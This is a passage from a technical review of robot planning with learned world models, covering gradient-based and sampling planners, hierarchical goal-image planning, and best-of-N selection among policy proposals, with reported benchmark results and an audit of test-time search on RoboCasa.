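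The result doesn't give a reliable rule for when to use gradients. Cai and colleagues had noticed a rank correlation of 0.82 between predicted and real gains in the first 28 agents. When they fixed their predictions in advance for 24 new agents, the correlation fell to 0.16, which is indistinguishable from chance. The gains also depended on tuning the initial spread separately for the refined planner. Without this tuning, the gain in the high-gain group was 44.9 points instead of 67.8, and refinement made one Humanoid agent 107 points worse instead of 60 points better.

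For the same number of evaluations, a decision also took longer with gradient refinement (41 milliseconds) than with extra samples (8 milliseconds), because a graphics processor can evaluate samples in parallel but has to run gradient steps one after another. CEM could evaluate many more sequences in 41 milliseconds, but Cai and colleagues did not test whether that would close the gap.

### Blurring contact or misplacing it

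A network that blurs a contact may help a gradient-based method, because the blur provides a slope where the real system has none. Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *PWM* with a ball thrown towards a wall. They trained two networks to predict a throw's distance from its angle, one with SimNorm, the normalisation TD-MPC2 uses in its latent state. They then ran gradient descent from the same starting angle. The last column shows how far the result fell short of the best possible throw.

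| Function used for gradient descent | Prediction error | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| True dynamics | 0 | 16.85 |
| Ordinary network | 0.71 | 16.05 |
| Network with SimNorm | 1.13 | 3.47 |

The least accurate function led to the best throw. The ordinary network also smoothed the jump but created a new local minimum, so smoothing alone was not enough. Georgiev and colleagues then trained policies by differentiating through learned models of five simulated bodies. These policies earned more reward than those trained with SHAC, which uses the simulator's true derivatives. However, the approach did not scale well to the largest body, which had 152 action components.

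Accuracy can still matter. *∇PO* found that SHAC performed poorly on its humanoid partly because rare, enormous derivatives dominated its updates, so some of the advantage that Georgiev and colleagues measured may come from this weakness. When *∇PO* limited outliers in both exact and learned-model derivatives, the exact ones did slightly better, scoring 0.883 against 0.869 after the same number of updates. The quality of the learned model also mattered. A strong model's derivatives closely matched the direction of the exact ones, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.94, where 1 means identical directions. In a weaker model, the similarity stayed below 0.5, and between 13% and 30% of the derivatives pointed in the opposite direction.

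He, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Amortizing Object-Trajectory Tracking with a Differentiable Contact World Model* that a model's derivatives near contact can point the wrong way even when its predicted states are accurate. Their robot arm learns to move objects along given paths. During training, the simulator occasionally returns to an earlier state and tries two slightly different actions. The derivative counts as reliable if it agrees with the difference between the results and both actions lead to the same type of contact. A small network learns to predict this reliability from the shapes and positions of the surfaces. The method then reduces the influence of derivatives that pass through unreliable steps and relies more on a value function.

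The trained policy successfully followed 78.2% of the test paths. It reached a set success rate with 12.7 times fewer simulator steps than PPO, a standard method that doesn't use derivatives of the dynamics. The method also gives the model an artificial slope before contact, like the one in ∇PO, so the prediction stays sharp while the derivative still guides the gripper to the object. A planner could use the same reliability estimate to decide when to follow gradients or sample, but He, Hu and colleagues used it only to train a policy.

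Blurring can harm a planner because the model predicts forces where nothing touches. In the earlier example, the block moves by 0.08 when averaged over noise, even if the hand stops one unit short. A planner that treats this average as a prediction may score a movement as progress when it never reaches the block. *Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes* (2026) reports that simply planning with smoothed contact often fails in this way, because the robot loses contact too early. The effect of a position error depends on the type of contact. A model that misplaces the block by 1 millimetre mispredicts its displacement by at most 1 millimetre, but a model that misplaces the switch by the same distance can predict success for a movement that fails completely.

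More information about contact can reduce such errors. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) gave a learned model explicit information about contacts, which lowered its prediction errors and made long predictions more stable, both in simulation and with real objects. *ContactWorld* (2026) added touch to vision and planned with CEM. It also trained its model so that successive latent states change smoothly.

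Push-T directly tests where planning fails around contact, because the agent must first reach the block and then push it into position. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) planned with CEM and counted failures before and after contact separately. When the planner scored plans by their distance from the goal in latent space, it had no failures before contact and an average of six after it. With the same model but a learned cost based on progress over time, it had roughly twice as many failures after contact. Some failures during contact therefore come from how the planner scores predicted states rather than from the predicted dynamics. Using the learned cost far from the block and latent distance near it did not improve on latent distance alone, with success rates of 84% and 86% respectively.

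## Planning toward a goal image

Planners such as the one in DINO-WM search for actions that lead to a goal image, so a new task requires only a new image, with no task-specific reward or policy.

### From two images to an action

The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal image into latent states. CEM then searches for the action sequence whose predicted final state is closest to the goal. The agent carries out the beginning of that sequence, takes a new image and plans again.

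*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PLDM, a planner built for navigation that adds up the distances to the goal at all predicted steps instead of scoring only the final state. This favours plans that approach the goal early, but it also penalises detours, even in a plan that ends exactly at the goal.

### DINO-WM in simulation

Zhou and colleagues tested DINO-WM only in simulation. The table shows success rates over 50 pairs of start and goal. The last column is for a planner that used DreamerV3's world model, trained on the same recordings without rewards.

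| Task | DINO-WM, one plan | DINO-WM, replanning | DreamerV3's model, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 80% | 98% | 100% |
| Wall | 74% | 96% | 100% |
| Reacher | not reported | 92% | 64% |
| Push-T | 86% | 90% | 30% |

The two models did equally well at navigation, but DINO-WM was far better at Push-T, a block-pushing task. Its detailed image features seem to matter, since success on Push-T fell to 44% when the researchers replaced the grid of features with a single vector from the same pretrained network. Success also rose with more training data, from 8% with 200 recorded trajectories to 48% with 1,000 and 92% with 18,500.

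One search with 100 sequences and 10 rounds took 53 seconds on an A6000 graphics processor. If the plan covers 25 actions, as in Push-T, and the agent carries out all of them before replanning, planning takes about two seconds per action. An agent that replanned after every action would need 53 seconds each time.

The success rates also depend on the test settings. In *LaLa-World*, Song, Gu and colleagues (2026) retrained DINO-WM using its public code, then tested it and other models with the same planning settings. DINO-WM succeeded in 91% of trials on Wall, but only 59% on PointMaze and 66% on Push-T.

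### V-JEPA 2-AC on real robot arms

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies the same procedure to real Franka arms, a common type of research robot with seven joints. Its planning model, V-JEPA 2-AC, combines a frozen video encoder with a predictor trained on 62 hours of robot recordings, without rewards or labels for success. Each action is seven numbers that specify changes in the gripper's position, orientation and opening.

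The researchers tested the model in two labs that do not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy that also takes a goal image but chooses actions without search. Each figure is an average over ten trials in each lab.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
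| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The planner looked only one action ahead. It evaluated 800 candidate actions in each of 10 rounds, which took 16 seconds per action on one RTX 4090 graphics processor. It limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because the model's training data contained few larger ones.

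Replanning after every action corrects some of the model's errors. In one reaching test, the action with the lowest predicted cost pointed in the right direction but was only about half the correct length. A robot that moves half the remaining distance and then replans still gets steadily closer to the goal.

The researchers also planned with a version of Cosmos, a large model that generates video. Planning each action took four minutes with only 80 candidates per round, or about 0.3 seconds per prediction, compared with 0.002 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC. The Cosmos planner reached target positions in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task.

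For pick-and-place, the planner received the final image and two intermediate ones, the first showing the object in the gripper and the second showing it near its destination. The robot pursued the three images for 4, 10 and 4 steps, and planning those 18 steps took nearly five minutes per trial. Because a person had already divided the task into stages by supplying the intermediate images, the high success rates are not evidence that the planner could have found those stages itself.

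### Detours and long horizons

Without intermediate images, a plan that must first move away from the goal looks bad. Suppose a cup stands 40 centimetres from its destination, and the gripper starts at that destination, where the goal image also shows it. The planner adds the gripper's and the cup's distances from their positions in the goal image, and a lower total is better. The total starts at 0 + 40 = 40 and rises to 40 + 40 = 80 when the gripper reaches the cup.

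If the gripper moves 10 centimetres per step, it reaches the cup after four steps, and by then the cost has risen to 80. It closes on the cup in the fifth step. Each step back then lowers the cost by 20, so the cost after steps six to nine is 60, 40, 20 and 0. Only a plan longer than seven steps can beat staying still, and such a plan is hard to find by sampling, because almost every sequence that moves towards the cup and then misses it scores worse than doing nothing.

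*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports a direct test of this problem on a real Franka arm. Given only the final image, V-JEPA 2-AC with a six-step horizon failed in all 50 pick-and-place trials with a cup and all 50 with a box. When the researchers added one hand-made image of the grasp, the same planner succeeded in 80% of trials with each object. Evidently, the model could predict the necessary movements well enough, and the planner failed because it was searching for them with a single distant goal.

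Longer horizons also increase prediction errors and the number of possible plans. If one random action in ten is good enough at each step, then one random five-step sequence in 100,000 is good enough throughout, and only one ten-step sequence in ten billion is. CEM improves these odds by sampling around its best candidates, but only if some early candidates look promising.

### Planning at two timescales

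*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* addresses both problems with HWM, which uses two models that share a latent space. The low-level model predicts the result of one ordinary action. The high-level model predicts the result of a macro-action, a short vector that summarises a series of actions.

To train the high-level model, the researchers pick a few moments from each recording. An action encoder compresses the robot's actions between two of these moments into a macro-action, and the model learns to predict the later latent state from the earlier one. On the Franka arm, the recordings last up to four seconds and each macro-action consists of four numbers.

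Planning then takes place at both levels:

1. The high-level planner uses CEM to find macro-actions whose final predicted state is close to the goal.
2. The first state predicted along this plan becomes a subgoal.
3. The low-level planner uses CEM to find ordinary actions that reach the subgoal.
4. The robot executes the first action, and both levels plan again.

In the cup example, one macro-action could take the gripper to the cup and a second could bring the gripper and cup back. The high-level planner scores only the end of this plan, so the rise in cost along the way doesn't matter. The low-level planner then has a nearby target it can approach directly.

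HWM's search is also smaller. The single-level planner chose 42 numbers, seven for each of six actions. HWM chose eight numbers for two macro-actions and 14 for two ordinary actions. With the settings used on the robot, this reduced the number of predictions per decision from 216,000 to 98,000.

Given a single goal image, HWM succeeded in 70% of the real pick-and-place trials with the cup and 60% with the box, compared with 0% for the single-level planner. HWM also raised the success rate for opening and closing drawers from 30% to 70%. Its remaining failures came mainly from misjudged depth and near misses.

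The largest gains in simulation came on the longest tasks. On Push-T with goals 75 steps away, HWM raised success from 17% to 61%. On long routes through unfamiliar mazes, success rose from 44% to 83%. The maze result is less certain, because a separate comparison of model sizes in the same paper lists the single-level planner at 63% on these routes, which would reduce the gain from 39 points to 20. Larger single-level models did no better than smaller ones, so HWM's additional parameters alone don't explain the gains.

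HWM could match the single-level planner's success with as little as a third of the planning compute. On robot recordings, its low-level model took up to 16 steps to predict two seconds ahead, while its high-level model took only one. The low-level model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the high-level model was more accurate beyond about one and a half seconds.

A subgoal helps only if the low-level planner can reach it. On the Franka arm, macro-actions with fewer than four numbers often gave invalid plans, while those with many more gave subgoals that required detours to reach. HWM also keeps macro-actions within the range seen in training, which limits how much the search can exploit errors in the high-level model.

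### Choosing reachable states first

*Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents ID-WM, whose high-level planner chooses a series of states without using actions. The low-level planner then finds a way to get from each state to the next.

A planner can't simply use the states on a straight line between start and goal in latent space. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with a network that could recover the action between two consecutive states almost perfectly. Planning was still poor because the states on the line did not form a valid path.

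ID-WM therefore generates its subgoals with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic sample. Given the current state and a noise vector, the model returns a state that the agent could reach within a fixed number of steps. A different noise vector gives a different reachable state, so the noise acts as a high-level action. CEM searches for a sequence of five noise vectors that leads to the goal. A penalty discourages unusually large noise values, because the model might generate impossible transitions from them. A second CEM search then finds the actions that lead to each subgoal.

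The main tests used exact positions and angles instead of images. On Push-T with random start and goal positions, ID-WM succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 21% for a single-level planner. ID-WM was slower, taking 53 seconds to reach a goal compared with 17, but allowing the single-level planner three times as many replans raised its success only to 28%. Success also depended on how planning was divided between the levels. In a version of the task with more varied training data, five subgoals spaced five model steps apart gave 96% success, while 25 subgoals spaced one step apart gave 6%.

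Planning from images was harder. Both ID-WM and HWM have results on Push-T with DINO-WM as the low-level model:

| Source of the results | Planner | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HWM paper | DINO-WM | 84% | 55% | 17% |
| HWM paper | HWM | 89% | 78% | 61% |
| ID-WM paper | DINO-WM | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| ID-WM paper | HWM, reimplemented | 96% | 46% | 14% |
| ID-WM paper | ID-WM | 90% | 60% | 50% |

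Zhou, Wu and colleagues had to reimplement HWM because its code for this model was not public. On long tasks, their version and DINO-WM both did much worse than the original paper reports, so the settings probably differed. Both papers show that planning at two levels works better than planning at one, but they don't establish which hierarchical method is better. With random starts and goals, ID-WM succeeded from images only 26% of the time, and DINO-WM never succeeded.

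### Tree search with a visual model

In *WorldPlanner*, Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues (2025) use Monte Carlo tree search to plan long sequences of actions for a real robot arm. They recorded about four hours of a person moving the arm and pushing objects with no particular task. They used these recordings to train both a model that predicts camera images and a policy that imitates the movements.

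The policy makes tree search possible with continuous actions. At each node, it proposes several short series of actions, and each series becomes one branch. Sampled MuZero similarly limits its tree to actions drawn from a policy, but WorldPlanner's policy has learned only to play, not to solve the task. Its proposals also resemble the model's training data, which makes bad predictions less likely. The search selects branches by the score

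total value / visits + c√(log N / visits)

where N is the number of visits to the parent node and c controls exploration.

The finished plan has 80 to 300 steps and takes just under five minutes on average to find. The robot then follows it with model predictive control. For every 0.4 seconds of movement, a CEM search with 16 samples and 10 rounds spends a couple of seconds adjusting the next actions to keep the camera image close to the plan. If the robot strays too far from the plan, the tree search starts again.

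WorldPlanner can score plans by their distance to a goal image, but its main Push-T test instead used either geometric distance or progress estimated by a network trained on videos. The progress estimate can give credit for necessary intermediate movements. From 100 starting positions, the search brought the block within 2.5 centimetres of its target 52% of the time with geometric distance and 69% with estimated progress. The better of two imitation policies succeeded 49% of the time.

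Like GRASP's, these success rates come from the learned model, so they could be lower on the real robot. The policies also learned from fewer than 100 demonstrations instead of the play recordings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning. Khorrambakht and colleagues show that tree search and model predictive control can work together on a real arm, with successful Push-T runs from three starting positions, but they give no success rate.

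### Does planning generalise better than a policy?

In an unfamiliar situation, a planner can work out the right action if its model's predictions remain accurate, while a policy has to produce that action directly. A fair test of this advantage trains both on the same data. Sobal and colleagues did this in simulated navigation tasks, comparing the planner PLDM with five methods that learn policies from recordings without rewards.

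The five policies outperformed the planner in familiar surroundings. With three million good-quality transitions from a two-room world, they succeeded 86–100% of the time, compared with 80% for the planner. When the training data contained no trajectories through the door, the planner's success rate fell to 34%, and four of the policies fell to between 8% and 26%. The fifth, HILP, still succeeded every time. It learns a latent space in which distance reflects the number of steps between states, and a policy that can move in any direction through that space.

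Every method could solve a maze with a fixed layout, but after training on as few as five layouts, only the planner reliably solved new ones. The planner also adapted better than HILP to the new task of escaping a pursuer. The researchers reversed the sign of its cost so that it moved away from the pursuer instead of toward a goal, and it escaped more successfully than HILP did. In these experiments, evaluating the planner took about 100 times as long as evaluating the policies.

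HWM's maze experiments give success rates for new layouts at different distances, after training on 25 other layouts:

| Method | 5–8 cells away | 9–12 cells | 13–16 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| HILP (policy) | 48% | 20% | 10% |
| GCIQL (policy) | 85% | 40% | 33% |
| HIQL (policy with subgoals) | 88% | 73% | 48% |
| PLDM (single-level planner) | 100% | 84% | 44% |
| HWM with PLDM | 100% | 95% | 83% |

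The single-level planner clearly beat the policies on short and medium routes, but not on the longest ones. Handling new layouts helps little if a planner can't search far enough to reach the goal.

ID-WM's experiments show the same limitation in Push-T, an object-pushing task. With random goals, an imitation policy and the single-level planner each succeeded 21% of the time, while ID-WM succeeded 77% of the time. With one fixed goal, the imitation policy and ID-WM both reached 100%, while the single-level planner reached 19%. ID-WM's advantage on random goals therefore came from hierarchical planning, not from using a model alone.

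The evidence for new objects is weaker. After training on four block shapes, DINO-WM succeeded in 34% of trials with two new shapes, compared with 82% of trials with new wall and door positions. It outperformed planners that used other models in both tests, but Zhou and colleagues did not compare it with a trained policy. Song and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC in a simulated kitchen excluded from training, where it succeeded in 16% of reaching trials and 34% of placing trials. Their own model succeeded in 41% and 47%. It takes actions as text, so it can learn from several kinds of robot at once.

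The planners and policies compared on real robots had different training data. V-JEPA 2-AC handled objects better than Octo in the two new labs, although its predictor had learned from 23,000 robot trajectories and Octo from over a million. *World Models for Learning Dexterous Hand-Object Interactions from Human Videos* (2025) reports that a planner whose only robot training was in simulation could grasp objects with a real robot hand, while a policy trained on the simulated data failed. However, the planner's model had also learned from videos of people, and the simulated data gave the policy few useful examples of completed tasks to imitate.

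The gap narrows against a stronger policy, π₀.₅-DROID, which takes written instructions instead of a goal image. In HWM's pick-and-place tests, this policy succeeded in 68% of trials with the cup and 36% with the box. HWM did about as well with the cup (70%) and clearly better with the box (60%), although it had about 1/77 as much training data.

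## Choosing among a robot policy's proposed actions

A policy such as π₀.₅-DROID can already turn camera images and a written instruction into reasonable robot movements. A planner for such a robot doesn't have to build its plans from random samples, as the goal-image planners do. It can draw several proposals from the policy, predict the result of each and execute the best. Researchers call this best-of-N selection, where N is the number of proposals. One decision has four steps:

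1. The policy generates N action chunks, each a short sequence of movements.
2. A world model predicts the outcome of each chunk.
3. A scorer, such as a value function, rates each predicted outcome.
4. The robot executes the chunk with the highest score, then starts again from a new observation.

The proposals differ because many of these policies are diffusion models, which start from random noise.

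Best-of-N selection stops after one round of sampling and scoring, whereas CEM would use the scores to sample better sequences in a second round. Best-of-N selection therefore can't find an action that the policy would never propose, but it stays close to behaviour the policy has learned, which gives the search fewer chances to exploit errors in the model.

### When a choice can help

Suppose a policy proposes two chunks, and each would lead to success with probability p. Let d be the probability that one would succeed and the other fail, and let q be the probability that the scorer then prefers the successful one. The success rate with selection is

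p + d(q − ½)

The scorer matters only when the outcomes differ. In those cases, a random choice would be right half the time, and the scorer is right a fraction q of the time.

With p = 50% and independent outcomes, d is also 50%, and a scorer that is right 80% of the time raises the success rate from 50% to 65%. If the two outcomes agree nine times out of ten, the same scorer raises it only to 53%. A scorer that is right 40% of the time lowers the success rate to 45% when the outcomes are independent, so the robot would do better without it.

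Choosing among a policy's proposed actions improves results only if the proposals lead to different outcomes and the scorer ranks them correctly. More proposals make it more likely that at least one is good, but also that the scorer overrates a bad one.

### Ranking proposals or improving them

A planner can also start from a proposal and improve it. *Inference-Time Enhancement of Generative Robot Policies via Predictive World Modeling* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares both approaches, using the same policy and the same learned world model, in a framework called generative predictive control (GPC). Its ranking version is best-of-N selection, and its optimising version improves one proposal by gradient-based planning. The world model generates each future image from random noise, so the same actions could lead to different predictions. Qi and colleagues fixed this noise at zero when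 planning, because otherwise the derivatives varied from one update to the next and the optimisation failed.

The table shows results on Push-T with camera images. The score measures how well the block's final position overlaps the target, with 1 for a perfect match.

| Method | Proposals | Gradient steps for each | Score | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 1 | 0 | 0.642 | 0.5 s |
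| Ranking | 50 | 0 | 0.698 | 5.8 s |
| Ranking | 100 | 0 | 0.739 | 11.7 s |
| Optimising | 1 | 25 | 0.791 | 39.1 s |
| Both | 10 | 25 | 0.882 | 374.1 s |

Optimising one proposal gave a better score than ranking 100, but it took 39 seconds, more than three times as long. The planner could have ranked about 330 proposals in that time, but Qi and colleagues did not test that many. Combining the two methods gave the highest score but took more than six minutes per decision.

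When the planner received exact positions instead of images, ranking 100 proposals scored slightly higher than optimising one (0.898 against 0.886). Ranking 1,000 proposals raised the score to 0.932, and ranking 5,000 raised it only to 0.934. Planning with the true simulator scored 0.952, so errors in the learned model lowered the score only slightly on this task.

The policy's proposals were essential. Without them, CEM, MPPI and gradient ascent all scored below 0.2 on the image-based task. Training the world model on recordings of random movements as well as expert demonstrations improved performance by about 10%.

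On a real robot, GPC also beat the policy alone at pushing a block and folding clothes, although Qi and colleagues ran only ten trials per task. The scorer for folding was a network trained to estimate progress from the predicted images. In some simulated tasks, the researchers instead gave the predicted images to a general vision-language model, which picked one. This avoids training a scorer for each task.

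### WEAVER on a real robot arm

Jain, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer*, tested best-of-N selection on a Franka arm with π₀.₅ as the policy. At each decision, the policy proposed four action chunks, and WEAVER, a learned world model, predicted the result of each over 12 steps. The five tasks were stacking bowls, putting a bag of crisps on a plate, standing a marker in a cup, placing a towel in a basket and pouring coffee beans into a bowl.

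WEAVER predicts latent states for two cameras, along with the positions of the arm's joints and gripper. Two small networks score these predictions without turning them back into images. One estimates progress on the task at each step, and the other estimates the value of the state after the last step. The planner ranks the chunks by their discounted rewards plus the discounted final value, as TD-MPC2 does.

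Selection raised the average success rate by 14% according to the abstract and the results figure's caption, but by 15% according to the text of the results section. The lower number is safer to quote. Fine-tuning improved the average by 38%, which is more than selection did by either number. The largest gain from selection on any task was 20%.

Jain and colleagues used the same world model and scorer to fine-tune the policy before deployment. They generated many imagined sequences, kept 1,000 high-scoring ones per task and trained the policy to reproduce them. This background planning could follow each proposal through several chunks because the robot wasn't waiting for an answer, whereas the planner at test time had time for only one. The paper describes the improvement as needing no real interaction, but the world model had learned from 250 real attempts at the five tasks.

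Jain and colleagues found that selection helped more on tasks where the policy was weaker. The progress network learned from another model's ratings, and they report that this model, Robometer, sometimes failed to distinguish a precisely placed marker from a badly placed one. If two proposals differ only in how precisely they place the marker, the network can't reliably choose between them.

### Different policies, different gains

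The World-In-World benchmark of Zhang and colleagues tests selection with learned video models in simulated environments. In its manipulation tasks, the gain depended heavily on which policy made the proposals:

| Policy | Success alone | Success with the best video model |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | 44.5% | 46.5% |
| 3D diffusion policy | 24.0% | 44.7% |

Both gains came from video models that Zhang and colleagues had trained further on robot data. Without that training, none of the five video models they tried improved on the vision-language policy.

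Zhang and colleagues attribute the small gain in the first row to the difficulty of predicting contact. That can't be the whole explanation, because the best result in both rows came from the same video model, SVD, on the same benchmark. The gain may also have been small because the vision-language policy's proposals seldom differed in outcome, or because they differed in ways that were harder to see in a predicted video, but a success rate alone can't show which.

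The benchmark's navigation task tests two scorers with the same video model, SVD. An agent has to reach the place where a given photograph was taken. It succeeded in 35.4% of 144 episodes without a world model, and in 43.1% when a vision-language model scored SVD's predictions. Success rose to 47.9% with a simpler scorer, which picked the predicted image most similar to the photograph. The agent succeeded in only seven more episodes with the simpler scorer, but it also took shorter routes.

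### Tree search with a simulator

*Improving Pre-Trained Vision-Language-Action Policies with Model-Based Search* (Neary, Younis and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLAPS, which predicts outcomes with an accurate simulator, whereas GPC, WEAVER and the World-In-World agents use learned models. VLAPS uses Monte Carlo tree search, so it can try further chunks of actions after a proposed chunk before deciding.

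VLAPS first collects a library of about 2,000 action chunks from the policy. When the search adds a node to the tree, it draws a few chunks from the library, mostly ones close to what the policy would do in that state:

probability of chunk u ∝ exp(−α × distance from u to the policy's chunk)

A larger α keeps the search closer to the policy, and adding a small probability to every chunk lets the search occasionally try chunks that are unlikely under the policy. The search favours chunks that it has not yet tried often and that the policy prefers. It runs the policy in the simulator from each new node instead of using a value function, and stops as soon as one of these runs completes the task.

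Neary and colleagues tested VLAPS on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with written instructions. For the policy, they used copies of Octo saved at different points in its fine-tuning. Each success rate in the table comes from 100 trials.

| Task suite | Early policy | With search | Final policy | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 34% | 97% | 86% | 98% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 50% | 86% | 91% | 91% |
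| LIBERO-Object | 6% | 73% | 19% | 54% |
| LIBERO-90 | 12% | 51% | 70% | 91% |
| LIBERO-10 | 0% | 6% | 63% | 84% |

On average, search raised the success rate of the early policy (after 50,000 training steps) by 42 percentage points and that of the final one (after 200,000) by 18. An even earlier copy, after 10,000 steps, solved about 1% of the tasks alone and 7% with search. In two of the five suites, it never succeeded with or without search. A search that stays close to a policy's proposals can help little if those proposals are almost never useful.

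The improvement from 6% to 73% is the largest in this line of work, but the search had advantages that a real robot lacks. The simulator predicted every contact correctly and detected when the task was complete, so the scorer made almost no mistakes. Each attempt could also take up to ten minutes. VLAPS therefore shows that much better behaviour is often close to what a policy already proposes, but not that a learned model could identify it.

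### The gain reported for Cosmos Policy

*Cosmos Policy* describes a planner that uses a network and a copy of it. The original proposes actions, and the copy, trained further on 648 recorded attempts, predicts the results and their values. After this training, the copy more accurately predicted when the gripper would lose hold of a bag's slider, which the original could miss.

For each proposal, the planner generates three possible futures and estimates the value of each five times. It then checks whether most of the 15 estimates predict success or failure, and averages only those in the majority so that a few stray estimates don't determine the choice. For example, if there were only five estimates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the score would be 0.87, while an ordinary average would be 0.58.

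The researchers tested planning on two hard tasks with a real two-armed robot: collecting scattered sweets in a bowl and putting a sweet into a sealable bag. They chose difficult starting positions. Planning raised the average score, which gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, by 12.5 points. Planning also did better than a version that estimated an action's value without predicting its result. The robot took about five seconds to make each decision, then moved for two seconds.

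The paper's much-quoted success rate of 67.1% on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, comes from the policy acting without planning.

### The audit on RoboCasa

*When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* tested whether choosing among proposals could have helped Cosmos Policy on RoboCasa. The researchers saved 263 states from four tasks and generated eight proposals in each. For each proposal, they twice reset the simulator to the saved state, executed the proposal's first 16 actions and let the policy finish the task on its own, so they knew what each choice would have led to.

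Choosing by the model's own value estimates gave a success rate 1.66 percentage points lower than choosing at random, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.49 to −0.71. Much of the loss came from one task, turning on a stove, but the difference stayed negative without it. The estimated values of the eight proposals were also nearly identical, with a typical standard deviation of about 0.0003, so they provided little basis for choosing among the proposals.

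A better scorer would have had few chances to improve the result. In 82% of the states, all eight proposals had the same outcome in both repeats. Even a hindsight oracle, a hypothetical selector that picks proposals by their real outcomes, would have gained only 1.40 points, with an interval from −0.25 to +3.40, so the true gain could be zero.

The oracle gains 7.1 points when it is scored on the same results it used to pick the best proposal. Much of that gain is luck, due to the selection bias described earlier. The 1.40-point gain comes from scoring the choice on results that didn't influence it, which avoids this bias. In 20 states, one proposal succeeded both times while another failed both times, but chance alone would produce about 15 such states.

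The proposed movements differed at least as much in the states where the outcome never varied as in the other states. A robot can reach for a cup along several paths and grasp it equally well from all of them. The policy also kept acting after the first 16 actions and could correct a poor start. Drawing more varied movements would therefore not necessarily give the scorer more distinct outcomes to choose from.

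*Test-Time Scaling for World Action Models via Zero-Shot Geometric Verification* (Zhao, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a separate test, which used Cosmos Policy's value estimates to choose among proposed actions at every decision on RoboCasa. The success rate was between 65.2% and 66.1% with 2 to 16 proposals, compared with 66.3% when the robot executed the first one.

The audit doesn't refute the 12.5-point gain on the real robot. That test used harder starting positions, where outcomes probably varied more, and a planning model trained on hundreds of recorded attempts. The original paper treats this extra training as essential, but the audit doesn't describe any.

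The audit's evidence is also narrow. It covers one model in one simulator, with three episodes for each of the four tasks and two repeats per proposal. It changed a single decision and left the rest of the episode to the policy. A deployed planner would choose again at every decision, so small advantages could add up. The finding that the value estimates did not help is fairly firm, but how much a perfect selector could gain remains uncertain.

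### A fault that grew with planning

The audit also found the cause of the simulator fault mentioned at the start. When RoboCasa resets a scene, it creates a new simulation before it has fully removed the old one. Finishing the removal can then destroy the memory where the new simulation draws its images. From then on, the robot's cameras return frozen frames, noise or a mosaic of repeated tiles, and the program reports no error.

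How often this happened depended on how the agent used its computation:

| Way of acting | Episodes with corrupted images |
|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.67% |
| Eight proposals, without separate predictions | 0 of 40 |
| Planning with separate predictions of futures and values | up to 65% |

The last figure comes from an unusually heavy planning set-up outside the standard benchmark. Drawing more proposals did not by itself trigger the fault.

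To measure the fault's effect, the researchers ran 200 episodes of the policy alone with and without a repair. Successes rose from 102 to 105 with the repair, and all three extra successes came from episodes with corrupted images. The published 67.1% is therefore almost unaffected. Planning is much more exposed to the fault. In these tests the fault only turned successes into failures, so it would tend to make planning look worse than it is. The audit's selection results come from data checked for this fault.

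The researchers released a simple detector with the repair. It fills the image memory with a marker before each frame and raises an alarm if much of the marker remains afterwards.

### Searching only when it may help

If the proposed actions are about equally good for most decisions, a planner can save computation for the remaining decisions. Zhao and colleagues developed a method that checks the policy's first proposal, using little compute, and generates seven more only if that proposal fails the check. The method needs no training and works with models that output an action chunk together with a predicted future image.

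The check compares the gripper's path under the proposed actions, as it would appear from the main camera, with the motion visible between the current image and the predicted one. If their directions differ by more than about 100 degrees, the model has predicted a future that doesn't match its own actions, and the planner starts a search.

To choose among the eight proposals, the method checks whether the predicted images from the main camera and the wrist camera show the same three-dimensional scene. A geometry network estimates the depth of each point from both views, and the score is

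inconsistency = average of |log(depth from the wrist view / depth from the main view)|

If the wrist view places a cup 55 centimetres from the main camera and the main view places it at 50, that point contributes log(1.1), or about 0.095, to the proposal's inconsistency. The robot executes the proposal with the lowest inconsistency.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method in simulation with four models:

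| Benchmark and model | First proposal | Search when the check fails | Search at every decision | Decisions searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, Cosmos Policy | 66.3% | 67.9% | 68.4% | 24.7% |
| RoboCasa, X-WAM | 80.8% | 82.1% | 82.5% | 25.2% |
| LIBERO-Long, Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 14.2% |
| LIBERO-Long, LingBotVA | 97.2% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 34.5% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, Motus | 87.8% | 89.6% | 89.9% | 32.2% |

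On average, selective search kept 74.8% of the gain while searching at only 26.2% of decisions. The check seems to find decisions where the choice matters. For Cosmos Policy on RoboCasa, search improved on the first proposal in 63.5% of the cases the check picked out, compared with 43.2% of cases picked at random.

The average gains are small, and success falls on some tasks. With X-WAM, searching at every decision raised success at making coffee from 73.3% to 83.7% but lowered it for doors and drawers from 96.7% to 92.1%. When the first proposal nearly always works, a scorer can prevent few failures and has many chances to replace a good proposal with a bad one.

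More proposals also made the scorer less reliable. Zhao and colleagues measured how often it chose a prediction because of an unusually low inconsistency, even though another prediction looked almost identical. The share of such choices rose from 7% with two proposals to 12% with eight and 32% with 16. In most settings, success stopped improving or fell slightly between eight and 16 proposals.

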